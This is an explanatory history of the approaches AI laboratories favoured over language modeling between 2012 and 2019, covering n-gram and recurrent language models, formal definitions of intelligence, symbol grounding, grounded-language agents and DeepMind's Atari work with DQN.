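# The routes to general AI that laboratories preferred to language modeling, 2012 to 2019

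## What language models and their rivals could do in the early 2010s

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. A program that could play chess, keep a company's books and learn to draft contracts would come much closer to this than one that only plays chess. Between 2012 and 2019, a fairly small number of laboratories and funders worked towards such a system, or towards machines that understand language. Most of them pursued programs that learn by trial and error in games, robots, databases of facts, and neural networks built for one language task at a time, rather than models trained to predict text, which later became the basis of general systems.

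Few people in the field expected quick success by any route. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of experts whose median answer gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" arriving around 2040 to 2050.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, character or word-piece, given the text so far. After "the sky is", a decent model gives "blue" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. People don't have to label the training data, because the text itself shows which word comes next. Supervised learning, in the usual sense, requires people to label each example with the right answer, such as "cat" or "dog" for each of ten thousand photographs, so that the network learns to give the answer for a new photograph.

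In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. The agent starts in some situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. Over many rounds the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, to collect more total reward. In the video game Pong, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are moving the paddle up or down, and the reward is plus one for a point won and minus one for a point lost. The policy is typically a neural network that takes the picture as input and outputs a paddle move.

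A knowledge base stores facts as relations between named things, such as "Paris is the capital of France", so a computer can look up the answer to a question about capitals. Pre-training means training a model on a broad task with plenty of data before adapting it to a narrower one. In *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, Pearce gives an example from November 2015, when Alec Radford and two colleagues trained an image-generating system on a large collection of pictures, then reused part of it with a simple classifier to sort a different collection. Radford later applied the idea to text in GPT-1 and GPT-2.

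### Predicting the next word

The standard language model of 2012 was a table of counts. Such an n-gram model takes the last few words, finds every place in the training text where the same words occur, and counts what came next. If "the sky is" occurs 200 times and "blue" follows in 50 of them, the model gives "blue" a probability of 50/200, or 1/4. (Working systems also hold back a little probability for words that never followed, since otherwise any new combination would count as impossible.)

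Perplexity measures how good these guesses are, and lower is better. Take the four-word test text "the sky is blue". Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 1/4 as an opening word, "sky" 1/8 after "the", "is" 1/2 after "the sky", and "blue" 1/4 at the end. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

In this example, the perplexity is the fourth root of 4 × 8 × 2 × 4 = 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a blind pick among four equally likely words. A worse model that gave "blue" a probability of only 1/64 would score the fourth root of 4,096, which is 8. The calculation also works in bits, the unit of information theory. The four words in the first example take 2, 3, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2, and 2² is again 4.

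Real text is much harder to predict than this. In his doctoral thesis at Brno University of Technology, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, Mikolov (2012) put the usual range of perplexity at 100 to 200. He also warned that perplexity exaggerates progress. Cutting it from 200 to 140 is a 30 percent reduction, but saves only 6.7 percent of the bits per word.

Tables of word-sequence counts have two weaknesses that more text reduces only slowly. First, they handle long sequences poorly. In "the sky above our heads is blue", the useful clue, "sky", comes five words before "blue", the word it helps predict. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so most long ones never appear in any training text. Second, the tables cannot represent similarities between words, such as the days of the week, so counts for "party will be on Monday" and "party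 will be on Tuesday" do not help predict "party will be on Friday".

A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates at each word or character and uses to compute probabilities for the next one. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) explained the training with the single word "hello". The word provides four training examples: predict "e" after "h", "l" after "he", "l" after "hel", and "o" after "hell". After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the correct letter would score slightly higher next time. The letter "l" is followed once by another "l" and once by "o", so the network can't predict the next letter from the current one alone. It has to keep some trace of the earlier letters in its hidden state.

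Recurrent networks made fairly modest gains on the field's usual benchmark, the Penn Treebank, which contained a little over a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text. A five-word table scored a perplexity of 141, and Mikolov's recurrent network lowered that to about 123. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) reached 117 with long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with special cells for holding information over long stretches. Mikolov had already reached 89.4, but only by combining several networks with older kinds of model.

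A small experiment in Mikolov's thesis is more informative than these averages. The linguist Noam Chomsky had called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless", and had offered "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as a grammatical sentence that nobody had ever said. Mikolov compared the probabilities that two models assigned to this sentence and to the same words in reverse order. The table of counts, which contained none of the relevant word pairs, made the grammatical version about three times as likely, while the recurrent network made it about 37,000 times as likely. The network had learned something about English word order beyond the particular phrases in its training text, though a single pair of sentences cannot show how much.

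### Choosing among candidate sentences

Around 2012, hardly anyone would have thought of asking a language model a question, because language models were components that helped other systems choose among candidate outputs. A speech recognizer, for example, turned a recording into perhaps a hundred candidate transcripts and scored each for how well it fitted the sound. The language model scored each for how likely it was as English, and the system returned the transcript with the best combined score. Translation programs did much the same with candidate translations.

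Mikolov's thesis shows speech recognition output before and after a recurrent network replaced a table of counts for scoring candidate sentences. With the table, the recognizer transcribed a sentence about Tokyo currency trading as "the unit increased against the dollar". The network's scores corrected "the unit" to "the yen". In the next example, the network introduced an error by changing "the German mark" to "the German market". Over the whole test, the share of wrong words fell from 16.6 to 13.1 percent. On a small Chinese-to-English translation task, using the network to rescore the 300 best candidates raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 48.7 to 51.2.

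In 2010, *Recurrent neural network based language model*, by Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, gave some evidence that a better model could make up for having less text, contrary to the common view that speech recognition systems needed more text far more than cleverer models. On recordings of meetings, a system using a recurrent network trained on 5.4 million words of similar speech got 23.7 percent of words wrong. With a table of word-sequence counts built from well over a billion words, the error rate was 24.1 percent. The network's training text matched the test better, which accounts for some of the difference, but a table built from the same 5.4 million words did worse, at 25.7 percent. The obstacle was computing time. The paper's most complex networks took several weeks to train on 6.4 million words, which a counting program could process almost at once.

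So the tables stayed in use. Mikolov's explanation was that better techniques needed much more computation and brought improvements too small to matter in most applications. Even the best rarely cut a speech recognizer's errors by more than a tenth, a reduction users would hardly notice.

Language models' results were also unimpressive on tests that came closer to measuring comprehension. Microsoft's Sentence Completion Challenge removes one informative word from a sentence and offers five choices to fill the gap. Random guessing scores 20 percent, and people score 91 percent. In Mikolov's experiments, the best ordinary model based on word counts scored 40 percent, the best single neural network 49 percent, and a combination of networks 55 percent.

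### The text that recurrent networks produced

A model that assigns probabilities to the next character can also generate text. A program draws a character at random according to those probabilities, feeds it back to the model as input, and repeats. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton did this in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), using a network of 4.9 million adjustable weights trained for five days on eight graphics processors. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", the network continued "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", then drifted to unrelated topics such as street forests and Jewish cities. The researchers described this as the most intriguing of a handful of attempts.

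The form of the network's text surprised the researchers. The network wrote one letter at a time, yet it spelled nearly everything correctly, invented plausible words such as "homosomalist", and closed brackets it had opened some thirty characters earlier. When given the start of a citation to "ABC", which never appeared as an author's name in its training text, it added a year and a closing bracket, and the way it did this depended on whether the citation had begun with a bracket.

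Graves trained a larger network, with 21.3 million weights, on raw Wikipedia pages, including their markup. It produced headings, bulleted lists, properly nested tags and realistic but fake web addresses. The sample often mentions missiles because the last full article in the training text was about intercontinental ballistic missiles. Graves noted that the text made no sense beyond short phrases. Graves thought a bigger network or more data might help, but that a machine with no contact with the world that words refer to would still not produce meaningful language.

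By 2015 anyone with a good graphics card could train a recurrent network to generate text. Karpathy published a blog post with code and samples of the output. In the imitation Shakespeare, characters with plausible names exchange lines in a plausible rhythm. The imitation algebraic geometry, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, compiled after a few manual fixes and included a proof that read only "Proof omitted." The post went viral, according to Thomas (2025) in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*. Its samples showed readers that the networks could imitate the form of many kinds of writing, but that the resulting text made almost no sense.

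A few researchers saw a link between language modeling and general AI. Predicting text well and compressing it well are nearly the same problem. Sutskever and colleagues cited, as speculation, the view that perfect compression would require understanding "equivalent to intelligence". They also suggested that networks with billions of connections might do better by brute force alone. Mikolov also took the link seriously, but thought it unrealistically hard for a machine to reach human understanding just by reading.

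### AlexNet and the question of what came next

In 2012 a result in image recognition reorganized the field. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs that people hired online had sorted into some 22,000 categories, and its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered that year's contest with a network that others later named AlexNet. The contest counted an error when the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent, and the runner-up had 26.2 percent. This cut of about two fifths in one year was far larger than the gains that language models were bringing to speech recognition.

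The network used ordinary methods and hardware. It had 60 million weights, a dozen times as many as the Toronto text generator of the year before, and trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that most vision researchers had until then believed in designing vision systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. They concluded that "with enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming", at least for complicated tasks with many noisy cues.

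Networks trained on labeled examples became the default approach to one problem after another. Pearce notes that by late 2015 nearly all of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) relied on data sets that people had labeled by hand. Perception began to look like a problem that engineering and money could solve. But a network that could name the objects in a photograph had no goals, made no plans, and could not hold a conversation about the picture, so researchers who wanted general AI had to decide what to add.

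### The laboratories and their routes

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the declared aim of building general AI, and Google bought the company in 2014. Google had already started an in-house team, Google Brain, in 2011 to train very large neural networks. Facebook AI Research opened in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the type of network behind AlexNet. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted general AI to benefit everyone. The Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, worked on programs that read and reason, with school science exams as one of its tests. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid universities and companies to work on robots and language understanding.

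These organizations knew perfectly well what language models could do, since they had hired the people who built them. Graves went to DeepMind, Mikolov to Google and then Facebook, and both Sutskever and Karpathy were at OpenAI from the beginning. Their employers' larger bets went mostly elsewhere:

- Reinforcement learning in video games, where an agent learns from the screen and the score.
- Self-play and worlds of many agents, where each agent trains against copies or past versions of itself, so that the opposition improves as it does.
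- Robots, which learn to handle real objects, often after practice in a simulator.
- Knowledge bases with semantic parsing, in which a program turns a plain question into a formal query and runs it on a database of facts.
- Networks for one language task at a time, such as translation or answering questions about a passage, each with its own labeled examples.

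## The case for learning by acting instead of reading

In games, self-play and robotics, the learner acts and observes the results. Researchers who favored these routes had a mathematical argument, based on defining intelligence as success at earning reward, and a philosophical one, that words mean nothing to a machine that has never encountered the things they stand for. By either argument, a program that only predicts text seemed unable to lead to general AI, however good its predictions became.

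### Intelligence as the ability to earn reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) condensed a large collection of experts' definitions into one sentence. They wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Hutter later joined it.

A definition of intelligence meant for any machine has to leave the goal open, so the agent needs a way to learn its goal. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent that understands language, and doesn't work very well even with dogs. Legg and Hutter instead chose the reward signal of reinforcement learning, much as animal trainers use food, and let the environment determine what earns it. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many land heads. If the coins are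 fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

The measure adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
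- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

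The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to score well on average if it makes the simple guess.

Suppose only two environments existed, a simple one with a 3-bit description and a weight of 1/8, and a complex one with a 10-bit description and a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.063, roughly 64 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter ranked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards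 after which observations. If someone changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it, while Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that might have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, or even calculate K exactly, so the measure is a definition and not a practical test. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, since much of the human brain specializes in processing the senses.

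A program that only predicts words takes no actions and collects no reward, so it has no score unless someone turns prediction into a game, for example by giving a small reward for each correct guess. That game would be one environment among infinitely many, and it would carry very little weight because a description of English is long. On this view, language is a skill that a general agent learns when doing so increases its reward.

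*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats intelligence as performance in decision making, as Legg and Hutter do, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, on which the weights in their definition depend. A more important gap for the choice between laboratories' routes is that the definition ranks finished agents without specifying how to build one. An agent that learned most of what it knows by reading could still score highly.

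### Words that lead only to other words

The psychologist Stevan Harnad had made an older, philosophical argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more signs that the learner doesn't understand, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. An adult who already speaks another language might manage it with great difficulty. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, helped by a first language and by their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he thought a computer that only manipulates symbols was in the same position.

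The usual reply was to connect the computer to a camera. Harnad answered that picking out the things words refer to is the hard part, and nearly the whole problem of cognition. His own solution started with the senses. Images of horses let the machine tell one horse from another. From experience, the machine also learns detectors for the features that horses share and that mules and stones lack. Harnad suggested using neural networks for this learning. The word "horse" then names whatever sets off the horse detector. Once the machine had learned enough words this way, it could learn others from descriptions, as a child who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

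Applying this argument to language models takes an extra step, because Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he hoped that neural networks could help solve the problem. But a network trained only on text has no horse detector. It has statistics about which words appear near "horse", and Graves and others doubted that these could amount to meaning. Teachers still present the argument in this wider form, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes text as ungrounded in the same way as other symbols. The dictionary example may be persuasive partly because a dictionary is small. It gives one short definition per word, while a large collection of text contains thousands of sentences about horses by people who have ridden and fed them. Harnad's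 argument does not settle how much a learner could recover from those sentences.

Demis Hassabis's original business plan for DeepMind rejected the idea that "language is intelligence expressed", treating it as a mistaken but highly influential hypothesis. He used to ask himself how much a machine would know if it had read all of Wikipedia. He thought it would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes, or what it feels like to pick one up. He also had in mind the AI systems of the 1990s, whose databases might contain the fact that a dog has legs but offered no way to match the word "legs" to the right part of a picture. He believed a machine would have to experience the world through a robot body or in a game-like simulation. DeepMind began with simulation, using Atari video games.

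### Language with rewards, and prediction without text

Some researchers accepted part of this case but still gave language or prediction a central place. One was Mikolov, whose recurrent networks had improved on the old tables of word counts. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), written at Facebook, proposed a machine that would communicate entirely in language but learn it through reward.

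"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" (2015) describes a program called the Learner that acts in a world made of text, like an old adventure game. A scripted program, the Teacher, sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1. Another program, the Environment, carries out simple commands such as "I move" and reports the result. At first the Learner types random characters until it happens to produce a command that earns a reward. Later the Teacher asks it to turn and move without naming a direction, and the Learner finds that a barrier blocks the left, so it has to turn right. Later still, the Teacher rewards it for moving twice and tells it that this is called "move two times". Eventually the Learner has to apply "three times" to turning as well. It starts reading ordinary text and searching the internet only after this training.

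Mikolov and his co-authors didn't want to start with a mass of text because a machine might simply memorize it. For example, a machine might have to repeat any sequence of symbols it receives. A large look-up table can seem to have learned this if the test sequences overlap with the training sequences, and with infinitely many examples nobody could tell it apart from a machine that had learned the idea of repetition. The researchers therefore wanted to score machines by how many new tasks they mastered in a fixed time. Their objection is a good one against a table of word counts, but it is weaker against a neural network much smaller than its training text, because such a network can't store everything and has to find regularities instead.

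The Roadmap was a plan. It reported no experiments and, as it acknowledged, had no concrete design for the Learner. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) criticized it for lacking concrete suggestions on some critical elements.

Yann LeCun, who ran the Facebook laboratory, thought that reward could play only a small part. In a talk at the 2016 NIPS conference, a large annual meeting on machine learning, he compared intelligence to a cake. Synced, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, while supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

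In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated how much information each kind of learning supplies: a few bits now and then for a reward, 10 to 10,000 bits per example for a human label, and millions of bits per example for predicting parts of the input itself, though he warned that the bits from prediction are unreliable. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's calculation that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so experience would have to supply some 10⁵ pieces of information per second to set them all. Only the senses deliver that much. In a blog post on another of LeCun's talks, *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments*, Piekniewski (2016) gives the practical conclusion: rare rewards are so weak a signal that reinforcement learning suits only games, where a computer can generate all the experience it needs, because the real world can't be run faster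 than real time.

LeCun's argument for predictive learning was close to an argument for language modeling, in which a model also learns by predicting parts of its input. The abstract of his conference talk, *Predictive Learning*, lists text alongside images and videos as raw material, and his slides include filling in missing words. But his main example was always predicting the next frames of a video, because he wanted machines to learn that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden.

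Video was a difficult place to start. A dropped ball may bounce left or right, and a network trained to minimize its average error predicts something in between, which appears as a blur. A language model avoids this problem because it can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, such as 1/2 each to "left" and "right", but nobody can list every possible picture. LeCun's group trained a second network to tell predicted frames from real ones, which made the predictions sharper, but he described the result as far from a complete solution. When LeCun (2019) presented the cake again, he had renamed its bulk "self-supervised learning" and still used future video frames as the example.

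### What it took to teach words through action

DeepMind tried to build an agent that learned to connect words to things, while other groups let agents invent their own signals. Hermann, Hill and colleagues, including Hassabis, put an agent in a simulated room with two objects (*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, 2017). The agent saw only the pixels of its own view and a one-word instruction that fitted one of the objects, such as a shape, a color or "striped". It received a reward of 1 for walking up to the right object and −1 for walking up to the wrong one. If it chose neither within 300 steps, a new round began. The vocabulary had 59 words, and the researchers did not program any link between a word and the appearance it described.

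With reward alone, the agent learned nothing even after millions of rounds. It started to learn when the researchers also trained it to make predictions, including the next image after each action and the instruction words that fitted its current view. The agent received a reward at most once a round but a new image at every step, so prediction gave the network far more to learn from. The result illustrates LeCun's cake analogy on a small scale, and it came from a laboratory committed to reinforcement learning.

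With these additions the agent did some of what Harnad had asked for. It could follow an instruction for a combination of color and shape it had never seen in training, as long as it knew both words. After learning "larger" and "smaller" on some shapes, it applied them almost perfectly to new ones. It did better than chance with "lighter" and "darker" on new colors, but made mistakes. It also learned new words faster when it already knew others. The published curves average the best 5 of 16 training runs with different settings, so a typical run would have looked worse. More complex tasks had to be taught in stages. To learn to fetch an object from a particular room, the agent needed four lessons of increasing difficulty, and it could master each one only after the one before.

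*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much teaching this approach would need if the teacher were a person. It used a much simpler world, a flat grid with colored balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and receives an instruction in a small, strictly regular part of English that still allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. A hand-written program stands in for the human teacher and demonstrates the right moves. The researchers counted how many demonstrations an agent had to imitate before it succeeded 99 percent of the time, and how many rounds of trial and error it needed when it learned from reward instead.

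| Task | Demonstrations | Rounds with reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among gray boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to the red ball, among objects of any color | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |
| Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–1,964,000 |

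A person giving one demonstration every ten seconds would need more than 17 days without a break to teach an agent to walk up to a named object in one room. After a million demonstrations, the agent succeeded only 77 percent of the time on the hardest level, which combined every skill. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that methods would have to be at least a thousand times more efficient for real people to do the teaching.

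They also tested some ways of closing the gap. Training first on an easier level cut the demonstrations needed for picking up an object by its location from over 200,000 to between 71,000 and 89,000. But a badly chosen first level could increase the number needed, as it did for agents that practiced in a maze with a single object before learning the full maze task. Demonstrating only the tasks that the agent had just failed reduced the number about fourfold in the easiest case and by half or less in two others. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three small changes to the network, which then needed as little as a third of the experience when learning from reward and reached 90.4 percent on the hardest level when learning by imitation. These gains were useful but far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

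So agents could learn the meaning of words by acting, but the training they needed rose steeply even in toy worlds. In both projects the agent started with no knowledge of English. It had to work out what "red" meant from rewards, predictions or demonstrations, without drawing on the enormous amount of text in which people had already used the word.

### The reply from compression

Supporters of text prediction had a reply to these arguments well before DeepMind existed. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) observed that guessing the next word after "Roses are" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?"

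File compression makes this measurable. A compressor that uses a language model needs log₂(1/p) bits to encode a word to which the model gave probability p. In "The glass fell off the table and smashed", a sentence about Hassabis's glass, the last word takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2 and ten bits if the model gave it 1/1,024. Over a long text, a model that captures more about glasses, roses and everything else produces a smaller file, whether or not it has any physical experience of them.

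Mahoney also argued that perfect text compression is harder than passing Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. The machine can pass by giving the answers the judge expects from a person, but a perfect compressor has to match the real probabilities of human answers, including the ones no judge would expect.

Hutter put up money for the Hutter Prize, a contest dating from 2006 that pays people who compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia better than the previous record. Its announcement, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, presents intelligent compressors as a path to AGI. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) argued that solving compression would be equivalent to solving speech recognition and translation. The prize is consistent with Hutter's work on reward, because AIXI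 picks its actions by predicting what each would lead to, and it predicts by favoring the shortest programs that fit its experience, which is a form of compression. Legg also knew of the argument for compression, since *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier and shorter paper by Legg and Hutter, cites Mahoney's test.

Few people acted on the argument that perfect text prediction requires understanding, for reasons that were mostly sensible at the time. Real models were far from perfect prediction. Experiments with human guessers had estimated that English contains at most 1.3 bits of information per character, and Mahoney noted in 1999 that no compression program had reached this figure. A model can also save many bits by learning spelling, common phrases and grammar before knowledge of the world makes much difference. Nobody knew how much further models had to improve before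 their predictions required anything like understanding, and the nonsense that recurrent networks wrote between 2011 and 2015 suggested that they had a long way to go.

The prize's rules discouraged the approach that later worked. The essayist Gwern describes its theory as impeccable but its rules as harsh. Programs have to run on roughly one processor core with under 10 gigabytes of memory, and the size of the program counts towards the size of the compressed file. In the later form of the contest, contestants must compress a gigabyte of text to less than 110 megabytes. A pre-trained network with 100 million weights, at one byte each, would use up nearly all of that, leaving little room for the compressed text.

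Another objection was that even a perfect predictor has no goals and chooses no actions. In the early 2010s, this was a strong reason to prefer agents, which visibly acted. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was still making this objection in 2025, and Karpathy answered him.

Hassabis changed his mind about language after the release of ChatGPT. He told his biographer that one of two things he had misjudged was how grounded language is, which was more than he had thought. He reasoned that language models learn from the people companies pay to test them and give feedback, and that these people have experienced the world directly. This is probably only part of the answer, since the people who wrote the training text had also experienced the world directly.

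Hassabis had also overestimated the variety of human life. Some years earlier, he might have guessed that it would take 10⁵⁰ bits to describe everything people do. The internet holds roughly 14 trillion words, on the order of 10¹³, and models that learn from them seem to capture most of what people do. The comparison is loose, because it sets bits against words, and because the size of the internet shows how much people have written rather than how many things they can do. But he had expected a model trained on all those words to be pathetic, and it wasn't. He could not have learned from Legg and Hutter's formula or Harnad's dictionary how much of the world people had already put into writing, and when he wrote his business plan nobody had trained a model large enough to find out.

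## Deep reinforcement learning in video games

DeepMind began with games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The games suited Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence because there were dozens of them, people outside AI had designed them, and the score could serve as the reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) presented a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN, that learned seven of these games from the picture on the screen.

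Experience with similar methods was discouraging. Twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon better than any person by training a small neural network on games against itself. The same method did worse at chess, Go and checkers, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice make a program try new positions. Others showed that Q-learning, the method DQN later used, can diverge when a neural network supplies its estimates, meaning the estimates never settle. Most researchers kept to simpler models and hand-designed features.

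### From pixels to button presses

DQN looks at the screen, estimates how much reward each possible action would lead to, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The fuller version of 2015, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described in the journal *Nature*, works as follows:

1. The console draws 60 color pictures a second. The program shrinks them to 84 by 84 gray pixels and stacks the four most recent ones, because a single still picture does not show which way a ball is moving.
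2. A network of the same type as AlexNet takes the stack and outputs one number for each action. Depending on the game, there are between 4 and 18 actions. The number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards.
3. The program takes the action with the highest number and repeats it for four frames. Some of the time it picks an action at random instead, so that it keeps discovering things. At first all its actions are random, and the share falls to 10 percent as training goes on.
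4. The program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a replay memory, which holds the latest million of these records.
5. It draws 32 records at random from the memory and adjusts the network so that each estimate moves closer to a target.

The target for one record is:

y = r + γ × max Q⁻(s′, a′)

- r is the reward that followed the action. During training DQN counts every gain in points as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores.
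- s′ is the next situation, and max Q⁻(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, according to an older copy of the network called the target network.
- γ is the discount factor, 0.99, which makes later rewards count for less. A point that comes 100 steps later, or a little under seven seconds, counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37.

If the game ends after the action, the target is simply r. The estimate then moves part of the way to the target:

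Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (y − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward the target y. In this form, the rule works for a table with one entry for every situation and action. Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table, so DQN changes the network's weights in the direction that reduces the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))². This also changes the network's estimates for similar screens it has never seen.

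Suppose the ball in Pong is coming towards the agent's paddle and the agent presses "up". Nobody scores, so r is 0. For the next screen, the target network gives "up" a value of 0.8, "stay" 0.3 and "down" −0.9. The best of these is 0.8, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. If the network's current estimate for pressing "up" on the first screen is 0.6, it is 0.192 below the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.192, or about 0.619.

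The agent can improve its estimate of a situation's value before anyone scores. When it wins a point, the reward raises the estimated value of the situation just before the point. Later updates pass most of that increase to the situation before that, and so on back to the moment when the paddle hit the ball. In a Pong sequence that Mnih and colleagues published, the trained network gives every action a value of about 0.7 while the ball is approaching. A moment later, "up" still has a high value but "down" has fallen to −0.9, because going down would now miss the ball.

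The replay memory and the target network are meant to prevent the divergence that had discouraged other researchers. Successive screens are nearly identical, and the agent's current behavior determines which ones it sees. If it mostly moves left, nearly all its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and it can get stuck there. The replay memory draws old records at random, which mixes in experience from many earlier stages of play and lets the agent learn from each record several times.

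An update that raises the value of one screen often raises the value of the next screen too. This raises the target, so the estimates can keep climbing. To counter this, DeepMind computed targets from a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshed the copy only at intervals. The 2013 version did not yet have this copy. When the researchers switched off either experience replay or the target network in short training runs, the scores got worse.

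### Scores on 49 games

The first paper compared DQN's average scores with random play and with an expert who had played each game for about two hours:

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
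| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat a human expert at three games, all of which reward quick reactions. Mnih and colleagues thought Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders were harder because they require a long-term strategy.

For *Nature*, DeepMind went from seven games to 49. The design of the network, the learning method and all the settings stayed the same, but each game got a new network that started from random weights and trained for about 38 days of playing time. The human opponent was a professional games tester with two hours of practice per game. To compare games, the researchers put random play at 0 percent and the tester at 100 percent:

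100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On this measure, the 2013 scores come to 560 percent for Breakout and about 10 percent for Q*bert. The researchers counted anything above 75 percent as human level, which DQN reached on 29 of the 49 games. It also beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and destroy more bricks.

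DQN did worst at Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no better than random play. The player has to climb down ladders, jump across gaps and get past a skull to reach a key before earning any points. This is an example of sparse reward, which is so rare that random trial and error almost never finds it. In Pong, by contrast, a paddle that moves at random sometimes hits the ball.

Suppose a game gave its first points only after 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. Random play would succeed about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), so training longer would hardly help. Until the first success, every reward in the replay memory would be 0, and the training targets would contain no information about which actions were better.

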